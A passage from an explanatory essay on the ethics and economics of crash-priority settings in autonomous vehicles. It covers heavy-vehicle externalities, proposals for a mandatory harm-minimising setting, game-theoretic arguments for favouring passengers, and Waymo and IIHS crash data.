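The evidence suggests that the weight of heavy vehicles is to blame, rather than aggressive drivers who prefer them. If the drivers were to blame, crashes between two equally heavy vehicles should be especially deadly, because both drivers would tend to be aggressive. But adding 1,000 pounds to both vehicles made almost no difference to the death rate (a statistically insignificant fall of 2%). Anderson and Auffhammer also compared vehicles that were heavier only because they carried more people. An extra 1,000 pounds of passengers raised the risk in the other vehicle by 46%, about the same as an extra 1,000 pounds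 of vehicle weight.

The result for equal weights also helps show whether the arms race is a social dilemma. White's draft imagines a town where crashes cost $150 a year if all vehicles are light, $190 if 40% are heavy and $100 if all are heavy. In that town, the arms race raises crash costs at first but eventually brings them below where they started. Anderson and Auffhammer's evidence suggests that this later gain never comes on real roads. Once all drivers have heavier vehicles, they are about as safe as before but have paid for more steel and fuel, and pedestrians can't join the arms race at all. Anderson and Auffhammer compare the drivers to spectators in a stadium who all stand up, and see no better but are less comfortable.

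In the draft's estimates that adjust for the driver's age, an extra 1,000 pounds lowered the risk of a death in the heavier vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points and raised it in the other vehicle by about the same amount. So k is roughly 1, and the extra weight shifts risk from one vehicle to the other without adding much to the total.

White's ratio is higher partly because it includes pedestrians and cyclists, and partly because light trucks, besides being heavier than cars, tend to have stiff frames and sit high off the ground. Anderson and Auffhammer found that being hit by a light truck raised the risk of death by 40% beyond the effect of its weight. The frames gave the trucks' own occupants little or no extra protection.

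The trade-off between protecting occupants and endangering others is worst for the heaviest vehicles. The Economist, in *The country's roads are nearly twice as dangerous as the rich-world average*, analysed 7.5 million crashes in 14 states between 2013 and 2023. For every life that the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks saved, more than a dozen people died in smaller vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that weight above about 4,000 pounds adds little to occupants' safety (Streetsblog USA, *Study*, 2025), and the average American car already weighs 4,100 pounds. Someone who buys a 6,000-pound pickup for protection therefore endangers other people for little extra safety.

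Few buyers would notice the harm they cause. Anderson and Auffhammer calculate in a draft paper that choosing an average 2005 vehicle instead of the smallest car on sale caused 0.000071 extra deaths a year in other vehicles, or about one death a year for every 14,000 vehicles. At $5.8 million per life, the external cost is $411 a year. Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated a much lower cost, $2,444 more for a light truck than for a car over the vehicle's whole life.

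The published version of *Pounds That Kill* puts the total external cost of crashes at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a fuel tax of $0.97 per gallon. Much of this is danger that owners of heavy vehicles impose on one another, and they would lose some protection of their own if everyone changed to lighter cars. The total is therefore not an estimate of the value of the lives a lighter fleet would save.

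### Rules, labels and taxes

The European Union has required new car models to pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005. The tests measure how badly the front of the car would injure a person, so manufacturers have to design bonnets and bumpers that do less harm. This protects pedestrians even if buyers don't care about them. But the tests do not limit weight, so drivers still have the same reason to buy a heavier car than their neighbours.

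The modest British result is what we would expect if these rules worked, but it could also be because SUVs in Britain tend to be smaller than American ones.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, proposed one for cars, SUVs and pickups. NHTSA's *NPRM Pedestrian Head Protection Standard* would require bonnets to limit head injuries in impacts at up to 40 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this would save 67 lives a year. The proposal did not include a height limit, which Tyndall estimated would save 509. As of late 2026, the standard is still only a proposal.

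For now, American buyers get information instead. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the pedestrian tests that Europe's consumer-rating programme uses. The first results covered 2027 models, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. Buyers can use the results to choose a model that passed, but they lose nothing by ignoring them, so the label relies on the kind of concern for outsiders that people express in surveys.

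US fuel-economy rules may have encouraged people to buy trucks, because they set an easier target for light trucks than for cars. Heavy vehicles use more fuel, so the rules could otherwise have worked as a tax on weight. Anderson and Auffhammer cite research suggesting that the rules made a pickup about $200 more expensive relative to a small car. The fuel tax in their draft would have added more than $4,000 over the vehicle's life.

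In September 2026, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* changed the fuel-economy standards and how the agency classifies vehicles. NHTSA argues that the old rules pushed manufacturers into designs that did not match market demand. But if buyers don't pay for the danger they impose on others, market demand will favour vehicles that are too heavy, and fuel-economy rules that follow demand more closely will do less to correct this.

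A tax makes buyers pay for at least some of that danger and still lets them choose a heavy vehicle. Liability insurance could do this too, but most US states require far too little cover to pay for a death. The ideal tax would rise with both weight and distance driven. Anderson and Auffhammer found that an ordinary fuel tax comes close. In their draft, the two taxes differed by less than one cent per mile for 62% of vehicle models. They conclude that European fuel taxes may be much nearer the right level than the American one. Since 2022, France has also charged buyers of the heaviest new cars a tax per kilogram.

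Buyers seem to respond to such costs. The average new light vehicle in the United States weighed 4,060 pounds in 1975 but 3,228 in 1980, probably because fuel became more expensive and the first fuel-economy rules took effect. Fuel prices fell in the late 1980s, and by 2005 the average weight was back to its 1975 level. Taxes on fuel or weight are a poor way to protect pedestrians, though, because they do not specifically discourage high bonnets.

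### How far the comparison with software holds

Sales of large vehicles don't show how much people would pay for protection alone. Buyers also want space, as Anderson and Auffhammer noted in a 2014 summary of their research, and some want status or to tow a boat. A parent who buys an SUV with three rows of seats may never have thought about the danger to people in other cars. Self-protective software doesn't add space, so fewer people might go out of their way to get it.

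Raising k could also cost almost nothing, because a manufacturer only has to change a number, whereas a heavier vehicle needs more steel and burns more fuel on every trip. People who would never pay thousands of dollars for extra protection might still accept it for free.

Weight is also easy to see. Drivers surrounded by pickups have a reason to buy one, which helps keep the arms race going. They can't see the k of the car in the next lane, so they may feel less pressure to match it. But a hidden setting also protects the owner from other people's disapproval. This protection may have little effect on what people choose, since Gill's respondents chose similar settings even when told that others would be able to see them.

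The bigger problem with hidden settings is that their harm is hard to detect. Tyndall, and Anderson and Auffhammer, could study heavy vehicles because identification numbers in police reports let them look up each model's dimensions or weight, but the reports do not record k. If one manufacturer's cars passed slightly too close to cyclists, it might take years for anyone to notice the extra deaths and trace them to the software, unless regulators could inspect or test it.

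Software that favors passengers at other people's expense could be fixed much faster than heavy vehicles could be replaced, once the problem was found. A heavy vehicle may stay on the road for 15 years after the law changes, but a manufacturer can update the software in a whole fleet overnight. An equally quick update can also make the software favor passengers more, so a car that passed a test when it was new might fail a year later.

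A regulator also has less reason to rely on taxes to control k than to control vehicle weight. Some people need heavy vehicles to carry tools or large families, so a strict weight limit would hurt them. Neither purpose requires a high k, so a legal limit on k is easier to justify.

Even so, direct control over software does not guarantee quick action. Automatic emergency braking uses software to stop a car when the driver fails to, which can protect people inside and outside it. The United States has made it mandatory for future cars, but NHTSA has moved to give manufacturers two more years to comply (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

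## The proposal for one compulsory setting in every car

A government can more easily change how cars prioritise people's safety than how heavy the cars are. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2016), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the law should make every AV minimise harm. They think this would serve the interests even of people who say they would refuse to ride in such a car.

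### Leaving the choice to each owner

People disagree about whom a car should save when it can't save everyone. Liberal societies often leave moral disagreements to individuals, as they do with religion, and for cars that would mean a personal setting. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on the article, Pan (2022) gives two reasons for a personal setting: it respects people's autonomy, and neither governments nor manufacturers have the moral authority to decide for everyone.

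Gogoll and Müller use a dilemma in a tunnel to explain why somebody has to decide in advance. Unlike a driver acting on instinct, a computer needs some default response even if nobody has given it specific instructions.

The philosopher Jason Millar devised the tunnel dilemma in which a child blocks the entrance. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, he compared the choice of a car's setting to medical ethics and suggested that buyers should choose for themselves. Gogoll and Müller are sceptical of the comparison. A patient who refuses treatment mainly endangers themselves, whereas an owner who picks a self-protective setting endangers other people.

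Gogoll and Müller expect personal settings to produce a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

Their own model has three people and two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either car. Pan reports one expected death if the cars minimise harm and 1.5 if they are selfish. These figures fit a crash in which one car holds two people, the other holds one, and everybody in one of the cars must die. Harm-minimising cars always sacrifice the person travelling alone. Selfish cars save the people in whichever car controls the outcome, so one person dies half the time and two die the other half. Nobody knows beforehand who will sit where, so each person's chance of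 dying in such a crash is one in three with harm-minimising cars and one in two with selfish ones.

### Johanna's choice

Gogoll and Müller imagine a road user called Johanna, who plays this game against everyone else in traffic. As an invented example of the risk she faces, suppose that a country of 10 million people has ten dilemmas a year, and that in each one a car must kill either its only passenger or three outsiders. Suppose also that everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions.

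If all cars minimise harm, 10 passengers die each year, so each person's risk is one in a million. If all cars protect their passengers (here, any k above 3), 30 outsiders die each year, so each person's risk is three in a million. The table gives Johanna's yearly risk of death, in millionths.

| | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 1 | 4 |
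| Johanna's car protects her | 0 | 3 |

Johanna's total risk is 4 because she gets the worse outcome both as a passenger and as an outsider. Her risk as a passenger is 1, because her own car would sacrifice her, and her risk as an outsider is 3, because nobody else's car would spare her.

Whatever other people do, switching to a protective car lowers Johanna's risk by 1, from 1 to 0 if their cars minimise harm and from 4 to 3 if their cars protect their own passengers. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. It is dominant for everyone else too, so everyone ends up with a risk of 3 when they could have had 1. Johanna gains by protecting herself even if she is certain that everyone else's car minimises harm, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

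Gogoll and Müller also doubt that manufacturers could fix this by agreeing on a standard among themselves. Carmakers worldwide would have to join, and the standard would go against what their customers want. They conclude that the state should impose an industry standard on manufacturers. Bracanović (2019), in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the rule they propose: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

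A utilitarian would choose this rule, but Gogoll and Müller reach it by a contractarian argument, which justifies a rule by showing that the people who must obey it have reason to agree to it. Johanna can agree without caring about the total number of deaths, as long as she sees that she can't keep the 0 once everyone else wants it too, and that a law taking it away from everybody moves her from 3 to 1. In that sense the law serves her considered interest, even if she would break it given the chance.

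The contractarian route matters politically. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that a democracy can't justify rules for AVs by appealing to a single moral theory, because reasonable citizens hold different ones. The justification has to start from commitments they share, and wanting a lower chance of dying on the road looks like a good candidate.

### Who would lose by it

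The argument works for Johanna because her risks are average. In general, a person gains from the mandate only if their risk of dying as an outsider among protective cars is greater than their risk of dying as a passenger in a harm-minimising one. For Johanna, those risks are 3 and 1. For someone who is driven from door to door and hardly ever walks, they might be 0.4 and 1, so the mandate more than doubles that person's risk. The country would still have 20 fewer deaths a year, but the agreement would no longer be unanimous.

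People who never ride in a car are at the other extreme. A cyclist might have a risk of 5 if all cars protect their passengers and none if all cars minimise harm. This cyclist isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because they have no car to set and nothing to give up. The lower risk is an excellent reason for the cyclist to want the mandate, but it gives motorists no selfish reason to grant it.

Suppose that all the outsiders in these dilemmas were people who never ride. Motorists would then run no risk with protective cars and some risk with harm-minimising ones, so the mandate would make every motorist worse off. Purely self-interested motorists would instead agree on cars that minimise harm among motorists but protect motorists at everyone else's expense. Gogoll and Müller leave room for this bargain. Hardly anything about the rule matters more to outsiders than whether "all people affected"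 means only motorised traffic or includes pedestrians, but they say in a footnote that they can't settle this question.

We can take the cyclist into account by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be motorists or cyclists. The philosopher John Rawls called this deciding behind a veil of ignorance. Anyone who wanted only to survive, and was equally likely to turn out to be anybody, would prefer an average risk of 1 to an average risk of 3. This is a good argument for the mandate, but it is based on fairness. People who are driven everywhere know they will be in the car, and they have to be willing to set that knowledge aside.

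Brändle and Schmidt's account suggests a more direct answer. They point out that AVs put people's lives and bodily integrity at risk, and that a liberal democracy has to protect these as rights. The cyclist has those rights without offering motorists anything in return. But this doesn't mean k must be exactly 1, since a minimum level of safety for outsiders would also give them some protection.

Fairness might even require more than equal treatment. In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović (2024) objects that a mandate that only counts lives ignores the principle of justice that people's burdens should reflect the benefits they receive. Passengers get the ride and a pedestrian may get nothing from it, so on this principle passengers should arguably carry more of the risk, which would mean a k below 1. Bracanović does not propose such a rule, and thinks a rule that considered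 people's characteristics as well as their number would come too close to discrimination.

### Parents, and people who want others to go first

Parents choose for children, who have little say. A child with the same exposure as Johanna gains from the mandate, and a child who walks to school probably gains more, but a child who goes everywhere by car could lose. Even a parent who votes for the mandate has a reason to bypass it whenever the child is in the car. In the surveys, many people said they would accept danger for themselves but not for a young relative, so parents may be more tempted to do this than Johanna is.

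Parents have special duties to their own children, but those duties can't determine how a car should treat three strangers, who may be other people's children.

The mandate is also easier on families than it sounds. A car carrying a parent and three children holds four people, so it would protect the family if the alternative were to hit three outsiders. The mandate would most readily sacrifice people who travel alone. Gogoll and Müller wonder whether this would encourage people to share cars for safety and reduce traffic as a result. They also consider whether people would pay others to ride along, but think it highly unlikely.

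Some people don't want to take advantage of others, but they also don't want to be the only ones making a sacrifice. They would accept a risk of 1 if everyone else did, even though they could have 0, but they would not accept 4. For them, the law mainly has to provide reassurance that others will make the same sacrifice.

According to Bracanović, Gogoll and Müller expect that, without a law, owners who choose a moral setting will notice that selfish owners are exploiting them and switch to a selfish one. A mandate could fail in the same way if people came to believe that cheating was common. They might believe this wrongly, because nobody can see another car's setting.

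A compulsory setting could still benefit people who obey the law even if a fair number of others cheated. Suppose that one car in ten is illegally set to protect its passengers at other people's expense. Someone who obeys the law then has a risk of 1.3, made up of 1 as a passenger and 0.3 as an outsider. The cheat's risk is 0.3, which is unfair, but the law-abiding person is still far better off than with the risk of 3 that everyone would face without the law. With these numbers, that advantage would disappear only if two-thirds of cars were protective.

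### Ways round the mandate

The simplest way to avoid a harm-minimising car is to keep an old one. People who do so avoid the sacrifice but still benefit when other people's AVs spare them, which limits what a rule can achieve if it applies only to new vehicles.

Someone could also buy an AV and drive it by hand, if it still has a steering wheel, but this would often make them less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that driving by hand carries a yearly risk of 50 in a million and that an AV cuts this to 10, including 1 from dilemmas. Driving by hand to avoid that 1 in a million would raise the person's total risk by 40 in a million. Some people would do it anyway, because they trust their own driving or can't bear the thought of a car that might sacrifice them, and they would endanger outsiders as well as themselves.

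In a later article, *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020), Müller and Gogoll argue that the law should ban manual driving from regular traffic once AVs are significantly safer. A submission from Monash University to Australia's National Transport Commission makes a similar case and describes human drivers at that point as "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". The submission's test is whether driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. A moderately self-protective AV could pass that test if outsiders were safer near it than near a human driver. Banning manual driving would therefore remove one way of avoiding the mandate without establishing that k should be 1.

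A ban on manual driving would restrict people's freedom far more than a software standard does. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* objects that a duty to buy and use a self-driving car would need extraordinary evidence. A ban would be less demanding than that duty, since people could still walk or take a bus, but in a place with no buses it might have much the same effect.

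A narrower exception would let passengers take control in an emergency. Müller and Gogoll leave this possibility aside, and Practical Ethics points out that passengers may not have time to react. A passenger who did have time would face the same temptation as Johanna, but the risk would be much larger and more immediate.

Owners might also alter the car's software, or pay somebody else to do it. A standard for manufacturers makes this less likely, because owners can no longer simply select the protective setting. Few people would go to much trouble to reduce their risk by one in a million. But a modification that took one person a long time to develop could spread to many cars, so regulators would need to keep checking cars after sale and penalise tampering.

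Manufacturers have a stronger motive than most owners to raise k, because doing so across a whole fleet could win them customers. Bracanović (2024) notes that some carmakers said their vehicles would always protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, then withdrew the statements after a bad public reaction. A company that had learned from this might quietly raise k slightly, so regulators could not rely on its assurance that its cars follow the maxim.

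### Cars with no ethics settings

In a 2019 article, Bracanović rejects both mandatory and personal settings and proposes cars with no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another. These cars would still be as safe as possible for everyone. Bracanović concedes that a harm-minimising mandate would save more lives, but ranks cars without settings ahead of selfish personal settings. Bracanović also argues that cars without settings avoid the moral damage that the other two would cause.

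Part of the case comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Bracanović takes this to rule out treating people in ways we can't presume they would consent to. On this view, a car that kills one person to save three others is using that person for their benefit, even if the state wrote the rule. Bracanović imagines a committee that can freeze time just before a crash and deliberate for as long as it likes. If it decided who should die without consulting the people affected, it would wrong them just as much as the software would.

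A contractarian can reply that we may presume Johanna's consent, since the rule cuts her risk from 3 to 1. This reply fails for the person who is driven everywhere and is worse off under the mandate. Another reply covers both people. A surgeon who kills a patient for organs needs that patient's body to save the others, but a car that swerves to spare three people doesn't need anyone to be in its new path. Any death it causes there is a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers think this difference matters, although they disagree about how much.

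Bracanović also offers an argument for people who judge rules by their consequences. If doctors could kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients, people would be afraid to go near hospitals. The philosopher John Harris imagined a fairer version, a "survival lottery" in which a computer picks the donor at random from the whole population, but people would still be terrified. Bracanović thinks a harm-minimising mandate would cause similar fear, perhaps greater, because almost everyone uses the roads.

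But people already live with random deaths on the road without much terror, and the mandate would make those deaths rarer. Bracanović answers that the lottery would improve everyone's chances of survival too, and people would still dread it. That is true, but the lottery would drag healthy people out of their homes, whereas most people in a traffic dilemma are already in danger. The comparison fits best for a bystander on the pavement who was safe until the car swerved. Bracanović doesn't claim to have shown how people would feel, so the fear remains a conjecture.

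The more practical difficulty is that a car without ethics settings still has to take some path in a dilemma. If it brakes and stays in its lane, who is harmed depends on what is in front of it. Suppose that this kills the three outsiders in half of Johanna's dilemmas and the passenger in the other half. Everyone's risk is then 2, halfway between the mandate and universal self-protection. Johanna could reduce hers to 1.5 by getting a protective car, so a policy of no ethics settings would also need a law to enforce it, which makes it another mandatory setting.

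The proposal also barely addresses ordinary driving. When a car drives between a cyclist and a lorry, the room it leaves on each side affects how risk is divided between the cyclist and the car's passengers.

There is also an engineering reason to keep the rule simple. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default in a crash instead of swerving, and thinks that recommendations drawn from idealised dilemmas are ill-suited to what real systems can do. Philosophers have never agreed on why it is sometimes permissible to redirect a danger towards fewer people. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to shape the trolley problem, eventually stopped defending such redirection in the case of a bystander at a switch. Hölzer also warns that a system that reduces crashes overall may still shift risk from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users. A braking rule could do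 this unintentionally, so it needs the same scrutiny.

*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) examines a compromise in which the car chooses at random whether to sacrifice or protect its user. People who won't buy a car that is certain to sacrifice them might accept one that gives them a chance. With a fair coin, Johanna's risk would again be 2, and the country would have 20 deaths a year from dilemmas instead of the 10 under a harm-minimising mandate. The ten extra deaths would be worth accepting only if the random setting led enough people to give up more dangerous cars.

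## The proposal to favour passengers so that more people switch to safer cars

A car that favours its passengers causes more harm than one that minimises harm, but it could still save lives overall if many more people were willing to use it instead of driving themselves. The economists Eberhard Feess and Gerd Muehlheusser have modelled this trade-off.

### How the more harmful car can save more people

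Suppose that human driving causes 100 units of harm a year. The total would fall to 20 if everyone switched to harm-minimising cars, and to 22 if everyone switched to self-protective cars. Suppose also that 20% of people would accept a harm-minimising car, but 60% would accept a self-protective one.

- With harm-minimising cars, total harm is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 84.
- With self-protective cars, it is 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 100 = 53.2.

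The harm-minimising car would do equally well at an adoption rate *a* where 100 − 80*a* = 53.2, which is 58.5%, so it would have to be almost as popular as the self-protective car. If everyone switched, the harm-minimising car would prevent 80 units of harm and the self-protective car 78. The self-protective car therefore prevents more harm in total if it attracts just 2.6% more people than the harm-minimising car. If the harm-minimising car had 20% adoption, the self-protective car would need only about 20.5%.

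The example's result depends almost entirely on the adoption rates, which are invented. The surveys can't supply real ones, because a median rating of 21 or 59 for the likelihood of buying a car is not the share of people who would buy it. The example also assumes that everyone who switches used to drive, but someone who gives up the train for an AV probably adds to the harm on the roads.

### A regulator who expects people to refuse

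Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, use game theory to find the second-best level of passenger protection. A second-best policy is the best one available when people are free to refuse the ideal one. If a regulator could put everyone in a harm-minimising car, there would be no reason to favour passengers. Feess and Muehlheusser conclude that the regulator needs to set a rather high level of protection because people can keep driving themselves.

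In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Feess and Muehlheusser describe the conflict as one between two kinds of efficiency. Once a crash is unavoidable, the efficient response is to minimise harm. But before people choose a car, efficiency requires getting them to choose the safer one, and they may be less willing to do so if they expect it to minimise harm rather than favour its passengers.

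The best level of protection in their model depends on how much safer AVs are than human drivers, how much drivers care about other people, and how reluctant drivers are to adopt an AV.

A simplified game with the same ingredients shows how these matter. The regulator first sets k for all AVs, each driver then decides whether to switch, and finally the crashes happen. The regulator has to work backwards, predicting how many drivers will switch at each k before choosing one. Raising k is worthwhile if

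(extra adopters) × (harm prevented per adopter) > (existing adopters) × (extra harm per adopter).

In the example, the left side is 40% × 78 = 31.2 and the right side is 20% × 2 = 0.4. The difference is 30.8, which equals 84 − 53.2.

Drivers who care about others need a smaller concession, because they mind a harm-minimising car less and are glad that switching makes other people safer. How much drivers care is uncertain. Krügel and Uhl's German respondents would accept some risk to benefit other road users. However, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Radun and colleagues in which drivers were clearly reluctant to endanger themselves by veering off the road and risking a rollover to avoid a lighter oncoming vehicle.

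Reluctance to adopt an AV can raise or lower the best k. If people hesitate only slightly, a little extra protection may be enough to make them switch. But if they love driving or can't afford an AV, they won't switch at any k, and raising it only makes the AVs already on the road more dangerous to outsiders.

### Why a safer car may need more protection or less

Feess and Muehlheusser show that a bigger safety advantage for AVs can raise the best level of protection for their passengers, although one might expect a regulator to need to favour passengers less as AVs become safer. The simplified game can produce both results, as these invented figures show.

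| | AVs slightly safer than people | AVs much safer | AVs safer still, and popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if everyone used harm-minimising cars | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Harm if everyone used self-protective cars | 95 | 22 | 12 |
| Share who would adopt a harm-minimising car | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Share who would adopt a self-protective car | 15% | 60% | 91% |
| Actual harm with harm-minimising cars | 99 | 84 | 19 |
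| Actual harm with self-protective cars | 99.25 | 53.2 | 19.92 |

When AVs are only slightly safer than human drivers, each person who switches prevents little harm, so it isn't worth making the cars more dangerous to attract a few more people. When AVs are much safer but many people still hesitate, each switch prevents a lot of harm, and favouring passengers prevents more harm than it causes. When almost everyone already wants an AV, favouring passengers mostly benefits people who would have switched without it.

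A car that rarely crashes rarely has to choose between its passengers and other people. Favouring passengers with a high k therefore does less harm to outsiders, but it also gives passengers less reason to switch.

To work out the right k, a regulator therefore needs both crash statistics and the number of people who would switch because of a higher k, which is much harder to measure.

### Making pedestrians more careful

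In an extension of the model, Feess and Muehlheusser find that pedestrians and cyclists take more care when cars protect their passengers more. They count this as an additional benefit. People probably take more care because carelessness becomes more dangerous when cars prioritise their passengers. If every car gave way even when that endangered its passengers, people could step into the road and expect the traffic to stop.

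Some might even do so maliciously. Yoo and Slavkovik use a game to study pedestrians with immoral intentions who encounter AVs that protect either passengers or people outside the car first. There is also a reasonable argument for giving pedestrians the incentive to prevent crashes, since they can look before they cross, whereas AV passengers can do almost nothing.

But pedestrians already have a strong reason to avoid being hit by a car. A higher k would strengthen it only slightly, and only if they knew about it, which is unlikely when they can't see how a car is set. Small children would not respond at all, and being careful does not protect a person on the pavement when a car swerves towards them.

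Taking extra care also has drawbacks, so it is a benefit only if they are smaller than the harm it prevents. A cyclist who gives up cycling for fear of cars that favour their passengers no longer appears in the crash statistics, and neither does a child whose parents stop letting them walk to school, but both have lost something. If we ignored these losses, we could credit pickups with improving road safety by frightening people off the road.

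### How much safer robotaxis are

The best evidence on the safety advantage comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

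The table shows how crashes with injuries differed by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The federal crash reports record only the worst injury in a crash, so the figures don't include how many people were hurt in each vehicle. Airbags are a rough guide. An airbag went off in the Waymo 95% less often than in a human-driven car, but crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were only 82% less frequent. Subtracting the first crash rate from the second gives the rate of crashes that set off airbags only in someone else's vehicle. This was about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, or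 roughly 56% lower for Waymo.

So Waymo's passengers seem to have gained more than people in other cars, but this doesn't show that the software favours them. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo may set off the airbags in their own car but not in the Waymo, and the Waymo could have done little to prevent the crash.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. According to Waymo, their 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The reductions have therefore held up while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. The reduction is smaller when less serious crashes are included. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer crashes with injuries but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes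 of all kinds.

The human benchmark comes from police records for similar roads, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It does not adjust for the time of day or cover driving in snow, which these cities hardly get. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

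The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person with a new car would gain less by switching than the averages suggest. An insurance study partly corrected for this by comparing Waymo with recent human-driven models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

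The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to about 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

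Their sample included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show much about vulnerable outsiders. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Only Waymo's larger dataset shows a clear benefit to cyclists.

Almost half of the Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The injury figures are therefore a poor guide to passenger safety. This matters less for pedestrians, because an empty car can hit them just as hard.

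Deaths are even harder to compare. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

For injury crashes, then, the 80% reduction in the example is realistic for Waymo, but it may not be for other companies. They don't publish how many driverless miles they cover, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates.

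No crash statistics show how much harm a higher k would add, so suppose, pessimistically, that it doubled Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, from 24 to 48. Waymo would then have prevented 817 injury crashes instead of 841, and about 3% more driverless miles would make up the difference, provided they replaced human driving. Pedestrians would still have 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. This comparison is only a rough guide because it counts a broken wrist and a death equally, but it suggests that favouring passengers could reduce injury crashes overall even if it attracted few extra people.

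It also suggests that passengers would gain little from being favoured. Someone who rode 2,000 miles a year in a Waymo could expect an airbag to go off about once in 10,000 years. A promise to reduce that risk further at a pedestrian's expense is not worth much to someone who understands how small the risk already is.

### What keeps people out of AVs

People who don't know the numbers might still want a promise that the car will favour its passengers. In 2025, Nazari and Noruzoliaee surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio about their willingness to ride in AVs under different crash policies, and estimated the effects with a statistical model. In San Francisco, willingness fell across the scenarios, and people were particularly sensitive to policies that put pedestrians first. In San Antonio, attitudes changed less and improved slightly, especially when the policy favoured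 passengers.

This gives the model some support, but the questions made people consider a choice they might otherwise never have thought about. In Kim and colleagues' Korean survey, whom the car protected made no significant difference overall. A compulsory passenger-first rule deterred Takaguchi and colleagues' British respondents as much as a compulsory harm-minimising rule did. If buyers behaved like that, raising k would not attract any more of them.

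Actual use has grown quickly. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By March 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo reports. The growth partly reflects supply, because people can hail robotaxis only in cities that have them. The figures show that a company can attract many passengers before the public argument about k is settled, but not how many people stayed away, or whether they did so because of fares, fear or a preference for driving.

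Price isn't the only obstacle to owning an autonomous vehicle. In the AAA Foundation's *Alignment Between Preferences for Adoption and Perceived Safety* (2023), only 16% of respondents were interested in owning a fully self-driving car within the next couple of years, even if cost were no barrier. That survey predates most of Waymo's growth, so attitudes may have changed.

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) thinks the industry's biggest adoption problem is that good safety data has not produced trust. Most drivers believe they are better than average, and they compare the machine with the driver they think they are. Slotkin's example is a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when some Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. News coverage focused on the stranded cars, although no Waymo crashed and the fleet got through more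 than 7,000 dark intersections.

Overconfidence could strengthen the case for a concession, because it makes people refuse a switch that would prevent a lot of harm. But a high k is poorly suited to overcoming distrust. If someone doubts that the software will detect a lorry, telling them that it would prioritise their life gives them no reason to think it will detect one.

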